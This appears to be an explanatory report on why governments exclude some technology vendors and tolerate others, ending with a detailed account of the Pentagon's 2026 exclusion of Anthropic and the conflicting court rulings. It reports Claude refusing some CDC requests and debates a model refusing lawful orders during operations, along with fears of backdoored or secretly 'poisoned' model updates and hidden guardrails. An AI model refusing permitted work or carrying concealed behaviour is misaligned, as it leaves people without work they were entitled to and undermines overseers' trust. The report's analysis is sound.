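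The response was far milder. Denmark's digital ministry began moving from Microsoft Office to the free program LibreOffice in 2025. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which had already decided to make the same change, finished replacing Microsoft's email system that autumn. In January 2026 the French government announced that civil servants would switch from tools such as Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video service by 2027. Saving on licences was part of the appeal. Most of these governments were choosing another supplier rather than excluding one. France came closest to exclusion, since its rule covers the whole civil service, but it gave staff about a year to switch and did not call the American products a threat.

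### Allied vendors kept and domestic vendors dropped

When Britain banned Huawei, its mobile operators were left with Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia. Britain had no large manufacturer of its own to protect, so the ban is hard to explain as favouritism towards domestic industry. Allied equipment had also caused problems. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for more than 30 million people on the British network O2 and the brands that use it. That was a bigger disruption than any the oversight board attributed to Huawei's defects, but the government did not restrict Ericsson.

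Fujitsu, a Japanese company, had a much worse failure. Its Horizon accounting software showed false shortfalls at British post offices, and the authorities prosecuted hundreds of innocent people who ran them. Fujitsu kept winning government work for years after the faults came to light. In January 2024, after a television drama caused a public outcry, the company itself offered to stop bidding for new contracts while an inquiry continued. British officials treated Fujitsu about as leniently as Washington has treated its own suppliers.

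Governments have dropped domestic vendors as well. In 2013 Britain found that two British companies, G4S and Serco, had charged it for electronically tagging offenders who were dead, in prison or abroad. Both lost the work for overcharging but later won tagging contracts again, much as a debarred American contractor can earn back its eligibility.

China provides a more striking case. In July 2021, its internet regulator ordered app stores to remove DiDi, the country's largest ride-hailing service, days after it listed its shares in New York. The regulator accused DiDi of collecting personal data illegally. Many observers suspected that it also feared what American authorities might learn from DiDi's detailed records of journeys in Chinese cities. If they were right, even this exclusion of a domestic company was partly about a rival state. DiDi paid a fine of about $1.2 billion and could sign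 up new users again in early 2023.

### "Foreign" or "tied to a rival state"?

"Tied to a rival state" describes the vendors that Western governments exclude better than "foreign" does. Britain kept Ericsson and Fujitsu despite serious failures, and Germany did not act against Kaspersky until German-Russian relations collapsed, even though all three companies were foreign. The description fits China less well, because China has sometimes removed foreign products regardless of which country they came from.

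Officials don't treat a vendor as a threat just because its home government has the legal power to compel it. American law can force Microsoft to produce data that it stores in Europe, and European governments have mostly accepted that. The NCSC and NÚKIB both also looked at whether the vendor's home state had already carried out cyberattacks on their country and would probably do so again. That judgement about the state can change even if the product and the company don't. European moves away from American software suggest that some governments have begun to revise it slightly, even for an ally.

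Governments don't automatically remove a vendor with ties to a rival country, either. Britain accepted such a vendor as long as it could inspect the equipment, confine it to less sensitive parts of the network and be fairly sure what it would be buying the following year.

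## Is the difference a response to risk, or to cost and politics?

Officials who remove a Russian product and keep an American one could be responding to a threat, favouring suppliers they can control, avoiding the cost of a replacement, or doing what is politically easy. These motives usually lead to the same decision, so the best-known cases do little to show which one matters most. A few less famous cases are more useful because the motives would lead to different decisions.

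### Threat: capability, intent and opportunity

Security agencies commonly judge a threat by an actor's capability, intent and opportunity to do harm, and analysts usually worry much less about an actor that lacks one of the three. The Bureau of Industry and Security used these terms when it banned Kaspersky's sales in 2024, finding that Russia had shown "an intent and capability to sabotage or subvert" American systems and that Kaspersky's software gave Russia the opportunity. The Commerce Department's rules also told officials to consider the nature of the vulnerability and whether anything short of a ban would reduce the risk, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024).

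In this model, the vendor supplies the opportunity and the hostile state supplies the intent. An engineer's mistake also creates an opportunity, but the engineer doesn't want to hurt anyone, so officials see a flaw to fix rather than a reason to exclude the vendor. A misaligned AI model fits this framework awkwardly because, although it may be very capable and an agency may give it plenty of access, there is no recognised enemy behind it whose intent an analyst could assess.

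If officials think this way, exclusions should depend on how hostile the vendor's home state is, and hardly at all on how good the product is. Germany's warning about Kaspersky fits this well, because it followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and not the discovery of a new flaw in the software.

Hostile states often exploit American products. Chander notes in *The National Security Internet* (2026) that foreign software was not a key way in for either the Russian hacking of American politicians or the theft of millions of federal personnel records. Russia used SolarWinds' Orion, and Chinese hackers used Microsoft's email service. Adam Maruyama of the security company Garrison Technology similarly says in SecurityInfoWatch's *The Kaspersky ban and the ‘tectonic shifts’ dividing economies* (2024) that flaws in ordinary security products could give attackers "the same privileged access" as deliberately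 compromised software.

A good technical reply to this is that tampering is harder to detect when the developer did it. Friis and Lysne (2021), in *Huawei, 5G and Security*, explain that detection tools compare a suspect system with one known to be healthy. A healthy version exists somewhere if outsiders tampered with the product, but there may never have been one if the developer planted the malicious code. Reading all the code instead is unrealistic. They cite an estimate that one person, working without a mistake, would need 35 to 350 years to fully analyze Windows.

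An official therefore has a sound reason to fear a vendor that Russia can command more than one that Russia might hack. This justifies treating the two differently, but not being relaxed about the vendor that might be hacked. The states that might attack Microsoft's cloud were as hostile as ever when federal reviewers could not establish that it was secure.

### Control: what a government can do to its own companies

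A government can subpoena a domestic company's records, inspect its premises, sue it and prosecute its executives. If the company falls short, officials can hope to force it to improve, so they have less need to exclude it.

American officials had some of these powers over Kaspersky too. The company had a subsidiary in Massachusetts, and the Commerce Department subpoenaed it in May 2022. Kaspersky handed over documents, but the Bureau of Industry and Security still banned its products because Russia could compel the company too. Whether a rival government also has power over a vendor seems to matter more than whether Washington does.

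Chander argues that governments are turning this into a legal doctrine, "immunity from foreign jurisdiction", which requires that no foreign government be able to compel a supplier. France's cybersecurity agency requires immunity from non-EU law for cloud providers that serve government agencies and vital industries. The French finance minister said in 2021 that Google and Microsoft technology would be acceptable if French companies licensed and ran it. The American law on TikTok similarly let the app's Chinese owners sell it instead of losing the US market. In both cases officials would accept a foreign product once control of it changed hands, which is strong evidence that control matters in its own right.

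Ordinary users sometimes reason the same way. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* includes an interview with a Chinese user who preferred domestic AI because "as a Chinese citizen I can seek protection and defend my rights" if something goes wrong. It also describes a graduate student who preferred ChatGPT for complaints about university because the Chinese government would not see them.

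If officials keep faulty domestic suppliers because they can discipline them, we should sometimes see them do it, but there is little evidence that they do. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds in 2023 over its statements about security, but a judge dismissed most of the case and the commission dropped the rest in 2025. The board that severely criticised Microsoft could not order it to change anything. Legal powers can influence a company even when unused, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it does make the hope of getting domestic suppliers to fix their faults look optimistic.

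These powers are also less useful when a government buys AI. A subpoena can produce a developer's test results and emails, and the threat of prosecution can make its managers more careful. But neither lets officials predict what the model will do next, and even a fully cooperative developer may not know how to correct the model.

### Dependence: the cost of switching

Replacing a supplier costs an agency money, and the agency may work less well during the change. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes how foreign technology came into wide use. Small American carriers went on buying Huawei equipment after Congress's 2012 warning because it was affordable and worked. Federal agencies, police departments, farmers and power grid operators bought cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI. By the time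 the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025, DJI drones were standard equipment in many industries.

The committee expects the same problem with Chinese AI models. Businesses can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and replacing it can take months.

A government's dependence on a supplier should protect that supplier whatever its nationality. Chinese vendors kept 59% of Germany's 5G equipment market despite a 2021 security law, according to DGAP's *Evaluating Public Support for Chinese Vendors in Europe's 5G Infrastructure* (2023). The R Street Institute (2020) says other countries were reluctant to ban Huawei completely because of the price of rival equipment and the likely anger of the Chinese government.

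It can make sense to replace one product and keep another that is equally risky. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency runs a little-used foreign antivirus program and a domestic office system that every employee depends on. Each has a 2% chance per year of causing a serious breach, which would cost $500 million. Replacing either product would reduce that chance to 0.5% per year, avoiding an expected loss of 1.5% × $500 million × 5, or $37.5 million, over five years.

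| | Foreign antivirus program | Domestic office system |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected harm avoided over five years** | $37.5 million | $37.5 million |
| **Cost of switching** | $2 million | $400 million |
| **Net result of switching** | Gain of $35.5 million | Loss of $362.5 million |
| **Sensible decision** | Remove | Keep and repair |

This calculation does not include the vendor's nationality. Removing the office system would break even only if its yearly chance of a breach were 16.5%, more than eight times the level at which removing the antivirus program was easily justified.

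The example probably understates the risk of keeping the office system. A system that every employee uses costs more to replace than a marginal one, but a breach of it would probably also do much more damage. If a breach cost $5 billion instead of $500 million, switching would avoid $375 million in expected losses, and the decision would be close.

The calculation also applies only to products already in use. It can justify keeping Microsoft's email after a breach, but it is a much weaker reason to buy more from Microsoft, because each new purchase makes leaving harder. It barely explains why the General Services Administration offered Grok to every agency, since hardly any of them relied on it at the time and OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to cheap deals.

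### Politics: home bias and lobbying

Governments favour domestic companies even when they buy things unrelated to security. The OECD's *Using public procurement to strengthen national economies through industrial policies* cites a World Bank count of 533 discriminatory barriers in public purchasing between 2009 and 2017, which made them one of the five types of trade discrimination that governments used most.

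This bias is hard to measure because nearby firms often win contracts for good reasons, such as lower transport costs. In *Governments' Home Bias and Efficiency Losses*, García-Santana and Santamaria studied a million contracts in France and Spain, using the fact that "home" is the town for a town council but the whole country for a national ministry. If local firms sell much more of the same product to the council than to the ministry, distance and price are unlikely to be the whole reason.

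Even a good estimate of home bias doesn't show why governments favor domestic suppliers. AMSE (2023), the economics school at Aix-Marseille University, cautions that such estimates combine protectionism with other aims, such as helping small businesses. Governments may also prefer domestic suppliers because they pay taxes at home and are easier to monitor. These studies are also about who wins contracts, and a ministry can prefer local suppliers without declaring foreign ones dangerous.

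Officials don't treat all foreign vendors with suspicion, so simple home bias doesn't explain the exclusions. It better explains why officials are so patient when domestic vendors fail. American suppliers have employees in congressional districts and executives whom the White House will call, as it did with xAI.

The evidence on lobbying is weaker. In *U.S. Anti-China Tech Protectionism Is Sloppy, Corrupt, And Stupid*, Bode blames a direct competitor for much of the alarm about TikTok. That is an opinion piece, but its claim has some support. The *Washington Post* reported in 2022 that Facebook's owner, Meta, had paid a consulting firm to campaign against TikTok. This shows that a competitor tried to influence the debate, but not that Congress would have acted differently without the campaign.

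The timing of the DeepSeek order also hints at a commercial motive, though the evidence is mixed. On 20 July 2026, Axios reported that officials were considering purchasing restrictions and security warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Their concern had grown because Kimi, a cheap model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was gaining ground. The order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies is dated 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). But it followed a recommendation and a review by the Federal Acquisition Security Council, so officials were almost certainly considering it before that week. It also named DeepSeek and not Kimi, an odd choice if the aim was to hold back the strongest competitor.

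### How a supplier comes to count as a threat

Officials hear about many dangers but treat only some as matters of national security. Securitisation theory, which international relations scholars developed in the 1990s, tries to explain how an issue gains that status. Someone with authority, such as a minister or an intelligence chief, presents it as a serious threat. If an audience, such as a legislature or an allied government, accepts the claim, measures that would normally look excessive become acceptable. On this theory, even a real danger doesn't become a security issue until that audience accepts it as one.

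Friis and Lysne apply the theory to Huawei. The House committee's 2012 warning had little effect because Western governments still hoped that trade would draw China into the existing international order. The Trump administration raised similar concerns as part of a general confrontation with China, then pressed its allies to agree. European governments mostly accepted that 5G networks needed protection, but not the larger American claim about China. In 2019, Norway announced, without naming any company, that at least half of its 5G base stations should come from countries with which it had security agreements. No Norwegian operator chose Huawei as its 5G supplier, and neither Huawei nor China complained publicly.

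Friis and Lysne conclude that the fears about Huawei were consistent with technical expertise, but that geopolitics and economic rivalry also influenced the American response. They argue that the attempt to present Huawei as a threat would have failed if a simple technical fix had been available.

Once officials accept that a country's technology is dangerous in general, they may need less persuading about the next product. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes how the government moved from apps to restrictions on Chinese cars and similar plans for drones, with routers possibly next.

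The theory also helps explain the Grok case, since nobody with the authority to declare Grok a threat did so, despite the staff's warnings. But the theory is weak because it fits almost any outcome after the fact. Its supporters can attribute any exclusion to successful persuasion and any decision not to exclude a vendor to failed persuasion.

### Experiments on foreign labels

A cleaner way to look for bias is to describe the same technology as domestic to some people and foreign to others. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot that argued against their opinions. They told some participants that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese, but everyone talked to the same OpenAI model.

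Before the debate, Americans who thought the chatbot was Chinese trusted its intentions and integrity slightly less than those who thought it was American, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They rated its competence the same, and it changed their minds just as much. They doubted the foreign product's motives but not its quality, which is close to the distinction the Commerce Department drew about Kaspersky. They knew only the invented company's country, so some would call their doubt prejudice and others a reasonable guess.

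Legal jurisdiction has a similar effect. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, asked 1,734 people in the United States and Europe about an imaginary app that reads users' email to help them write. They varied where the servers were, whether the app was on by default and how much they told people about the privacy risks. Only server location made a clear difference. People were four to six percentage points more willing to use the app if their data stayed in their home jurisdiction, though in separate analyses of the two groups this preference was statistically significant only for Americans. Participants overall also preferred European servers to Hong Kong ones by 8 to 11 points, so they were not simply choosing home.

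Hostility seems to matter more than foreignness, though the evidence here is rougher. Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* reports a pilot with 199 Americans, whose support for using an advanced AI technology averaged 3.5 if it was domestic, 2.9 if a friendly country owned it and 2.6 if a competitor did. The sample was small and the statistical tests gave mixed results. A larger study, *U.S. Public Opinion and Government Regulation of Foreign Social Media Apps* (2025), asked 1,494 people which imaginary apps the government should ban. Risks to military, intelligence and corporate interests influenced them most, but they also cared about jobs and about whether the app's home country let American apps in.

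People outside the United States also tend to favour domestic AI. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports a survey of 405 Chinese people who had used both Chinese and foreign AI. The preference for DeepSeek over ChatGPT was stronger among those who trusted China's institutions more. A poll in several countries, reported by The Next Web, also found that people trusted their own country's models most.

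All these participants were members of the public. Officials have intelligence reports, lawyers and procedures, any of which might correct a bias. But they also have careers to protect, and will probably get more blame for a breach through a Chinese product than for one through a Microsoft product that everyone else was using.

### Are the bans protectionism?

Critics of the foreign bans think security is mostly an excuse. The Cato Institute's *Cybersecurity or Protectionism* argues that American and Chinese restrictions on each other's technology have less to do with cybersecurity than with industrial policy. Techdirt's *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The ‘TikTok Ban’* calls that ban "lazy, corrupt protectionism". After the DeepSeek order became public, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using "so-called national security" as a pretext, the state-run *Global Times*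 reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026). China uses the same kind of argument to exclude American products, so its objection is hard to take at face value.

Kaspersky told SecurityInfoWatch that it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products, and that the Commerce Department had acted on the "geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" instead of evaluating the products. Chander accepts that foreign surveillance is a real problem but doubts that bans do much to prevent it, because a hostile government can still hack American companies or buy the data. The bans also reduce competition and invite retaliation.

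Defenders of the bans reply that intent and legal compulsion are part of the risk, so a program that a hostile government can order changed is riskier than one it can't, even if both pass the same inspection. This reply is convincing for Kaspersky and largely convincing for Huawei.

The protectionist account also fits poorly with who gained from the exclusions. Removing Kaspersky from federal agencies freed up almost no business for its rivals. When Sweden barred Huawei from new 5G networks in 2020, the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson was the obvious beneficiary, yet its chief executive criticised the decision. Friis and Lysne suggest he feared that China would retaliate against Ericsson's business there.

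The critics have a stronger case about consistency. A government that cared only about security would be as suspicious of a domestic product that hostile hackers keep breaching as it is of foreign products. Leniency toward domestic vendors can be political even if bans on foreign ones can be justified.

### Cases that separate the explanations

Kaspersky is the standard example of a foreign exclusion, but its case and DeepSeek's fit every explanation. Both companies had a rival state behind them, were not under exclusive American control, had good substitutes and had few political allies in Washington. The other cases below are more useful for distinguishing between the explanations.

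| | Threat | Control | Dependence | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agencies remove Kaspersky and DeepSeek** | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| **Huawei stays in small American networks for years** | Poor fit | Poor fit | Fits | Partly fits, since rural carriers have allies in Congress |
| **Britain keeps Ericsson after a huge outage** | Fits | Partly fits | Fits | Poor fit for home bias |
| **Microsoft gains business after a damning report** | Partly fits | Partly fits | Fits for existing systems, less well for new ones | Fits |
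| **The Pentagon approves Grok despite warnings** | Partly fits | Partly fits | Poor fit | Fits |

Threat and control together best predict which foreign vendors governments exclude, and dependence best predicts how long exclusion takes. These factors explain decisions about domestic vendors less well. Dependence can explain why agencies keep an old supplier, but Grok was new and replaceable, and officials had warnings about it before they approved it. The simplest explanation for the approval is politics, including xAI's willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms.

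Anthropic is a harder test. No hostile state controlled the company, American courts and agencies had full legal power over it, and the military already relied on its model in classified systems. If only threat, control and dependence mattered, one would have expected the Pentagon to keep Anthropic as a vendor.

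## Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, and what did the courts decide?

The Pentagon kept Anthropic as a vendor, on steadily better terms, until February 2026. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and received their own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA) authorised Claude for the most demanding levels of unclassified cloud work. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Government customers gave Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and the Pentagon recorded no supply chain concern about the company until the dispute reached a crisis.

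### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The D.C. Circuit describes autonomous warfare as a use in which Claude could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for this, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so restricting the Pentagon to lawful uses would be a weak limit.

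In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

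Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, treating Claude as too dangerous to use, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

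Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

### From two posts to a removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

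Civilian agencies began to comply that day. GSA took Anthropic's models off USAi, its platform for federal employees, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. Within days, the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic products, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts and questions. The company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they lasted.

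The formal findings came afterwards. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under Section 3252, which covers national security systems, and FASCSA's Section 4713, which covers information technology more generally. Anthropic received notice the next day, but it told the appeals court that the determination itself did not arrive until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026). On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates this order to 6 March and adds that staff were to finish "as soon as practical".

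The 180-day period is hard to reconcile with the alarm in the two posts. In 2020, when officials believed that Russian intruders were inside SolarWinds' Orion, they told agencies to disconnect it immediately. Hegseth instead required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in its emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon may have had no choice, since Claude was then the only model available on its classified systems, but officials were still willing to accept the risk for up to six months.

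### The Pentagon's case

Almost all of the Pentagon's reasoning comes from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. In it, he complains about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", but he also makes a serious argument that the government's lawyers and two appeals judges later developed.

A military unit might rely on Claude to analyse intelligence during an operation. Anthropic has trained the model to follow a written constitution, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes as principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Amodei has written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Nobody at the Pentagon can tell from the model's weights how those values would affect its response to an unusual order. The next version will also come from Anthropic, which has said it will not support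 some lawful missions. Michael wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

Michael has also claimed that Claude's built-in policy preferences would "pollute" the supply chain. He seems to mean that Claude's values could affect what contractors make with it, even if the Pentagon never uses Claude itself. That would be a reason to ban contractors from using Claude rather than just cancel Anthropic's own contract.

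The government also pointed to three incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael said that at a meeting that December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. During an overseas military operation, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a comment to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the dispute over that operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

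By the summary judgment hearing in California, the government was expressing concern about undisclosed guardrails, according to Lawfare. These would be limits Anthropic had trained into Claude without telling the customer.

This argument applies even if Anthropic is loyal. If a tool stops working during an operation, the people relying on it are in equal danger whether the supplier was serving a foreign government or following its conscience. The Pentagon had a reasonable interest in knowing in advance what its software would refuse to do, a question that had rarely come up with ordinary software.

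### Anthropic's answers on access and testing

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic replied that it could do neither. Once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The ban on the two uses was only a contract term, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

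Anthropic also denied that a deployed model could drift. The model stays exactly as delivered, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Before installation, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test it on prompts resembling real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

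Anthropic also responded to the claims about the incidents. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the refusals once it learned of them. The only evidence of an "approval role" was Michael's account of the December meeting, where Anthropic had been offering exceptions to its own rules. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about.

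The government's position changed in response. In a sworn statement of 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second statement, a week later, dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually told the California court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They now said that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, secretly altered to reflect Anthropic's moral and policy judgments.

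Anthropic clearly won the argument about remote access. Its answer on testing is good but incomplete, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in circumstances they didn't think to try. Even a model that never changes can refuse an order if its training made that likely. Still, the Pentagon could have kept the version it had already tested, declined any new one and looked for another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made a similar point at the D.C. Circuit's oral argument on 19 May, saying that a government dissatisfied with the model could choose not to buy it. The government never explained why that would have been inadequate.

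### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under the two laws to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the orders on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

By then, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black box model. Lin observed that many companies supplying software to the military could put something harmful in an update. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it, and she found that this distrust was based on the company's questions and public criticism. The government had offered no specific reason to believe that Anthropic had tried to interfere with military operations or planned to.

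Lin held that this could not satisfy Section 3252, which requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read the law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about a contract, because otherwise the Secretary could use the label on any company he found difficult.

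She also found serious faults in the procedure. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available, but his six identical letters to congressional committees left out the required discussion of alternatives. The Pentagon's own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote this one while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

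The timing made Lin suspect that officials had written the reasons to justify a decision they had already made. Michael's memorandum appeared one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Lin held that the orders also violated the Constitution, because they punished Anthropic for speech on a matter of public concern and because officials imposed them without first giving the company notice and a chance to reply. She relied partly on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit ruling that officials should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. Lin thought notice would have been especially useful to the Pentagon, because Anthropic could easily have corrected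 the Pentagon's misunderstanding about remote access.

The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost only some claims against agencies that had taken no action or just interim measures, and its claim that the president had exceeded his powers. Lin's ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude.

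### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The same three judges would later decide the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war, according to MeriTalk. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

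On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk of the kind FASCSA covers. Anthropic had admitted to building limits into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Lin had also considered the CDC refusals, but she treated them as a commercial product problem that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix.

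The case depended largely on whether FASCSA requires a bad motive. The judges wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". FASCSA's definition of supply chain risk covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", neither of which implies deceit. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it so as to deny its use, even if the company does so openly and conscientiously.

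Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At oral argument, she had called the department's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Based on FASCSA's history and the context of its wording, she read it as a law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's definition, the risk becomes certain once a contractor is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable.

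That consequence seems to follow. Software licences routinely restrict what customers may do, and some products enforce the restrictions automatically. The majority's reading would let an official treat such a restriction as a supply chain risk if it hindered the department's work enough. The official would still have to make the other findings that FASCSA requires, but judges who defer heavily to the department on national security are unlikely to examine them closely. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, expects the ruling to make companies more hesitant about defence work, though it has an interest in saying so.

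The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice, finding that the department had told the company promptly and given it a fair chance to respond.

### Two readings of the same timeline

The two courts disagreed most sharply about why the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon did not punish it in 2024 or 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only after the company refused the contract clause. The judges concluded that the Pentagon acted because of this refusal, not because of the company's opinions.

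Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company clearances and praised it. The private negotiations had also stayed polite. The threats began only after the disagreement became public, and the orders came one day after Amodei's public statement. She inferred that the publicity, rather than the restrictions, had made Anthropic intolerable.

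Each argument rests on what the Pentagon had previously tolerated, and it had tolerated both the advocacy and the restrictions. Then, in early 2026, Hegseth began to insist on the new clause and Amodei publicly refused it. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a contractual refusal and political speech, so the dates alone don't establish whether the refusal or the speech provoked the orders.

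Other evidence favors Lin's view of the orders of 27 February. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and both orders went much further than protecting military systems required. The D.C. Circuit has a stronger case about the narrower exclusion it was reviewing. Even in his angriest post, Hegseth kept demanding access to Claude for every lawful purpose, and a less outspoken company that refused the same clause might well have been excluded too.

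### How both rulings can stand

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions under review** | The designation under Section 3252 and the orders of 27 February | The designation under FASCSA's Section 4713 |
| **Who must pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Whether motive matters** | Yes, because the law is aimed at covert sabotage | No, because the company's conduct is enough |
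| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| **Notice to the company** | Officials should have given it beforehand | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| **Outcome** | Orders and designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The rulings on the two statutes are compatible because Congress worded the statutes differently. A company could fall outside one statute's definition of an adversary intent on subversion and still be a person who might "manipulate" a product under the other. Congress also gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under Section 4713, so Lin could not have overturned that designation.

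The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile, because the courts explained the same week's events differently. Both rulings can stand for now because D.C. Circuit decisions do not bind courts in California, which is in a different federal circuit. The government had appealed Lin's provisional March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Ninth Circuit judges may therefore have to consider the same facts again.

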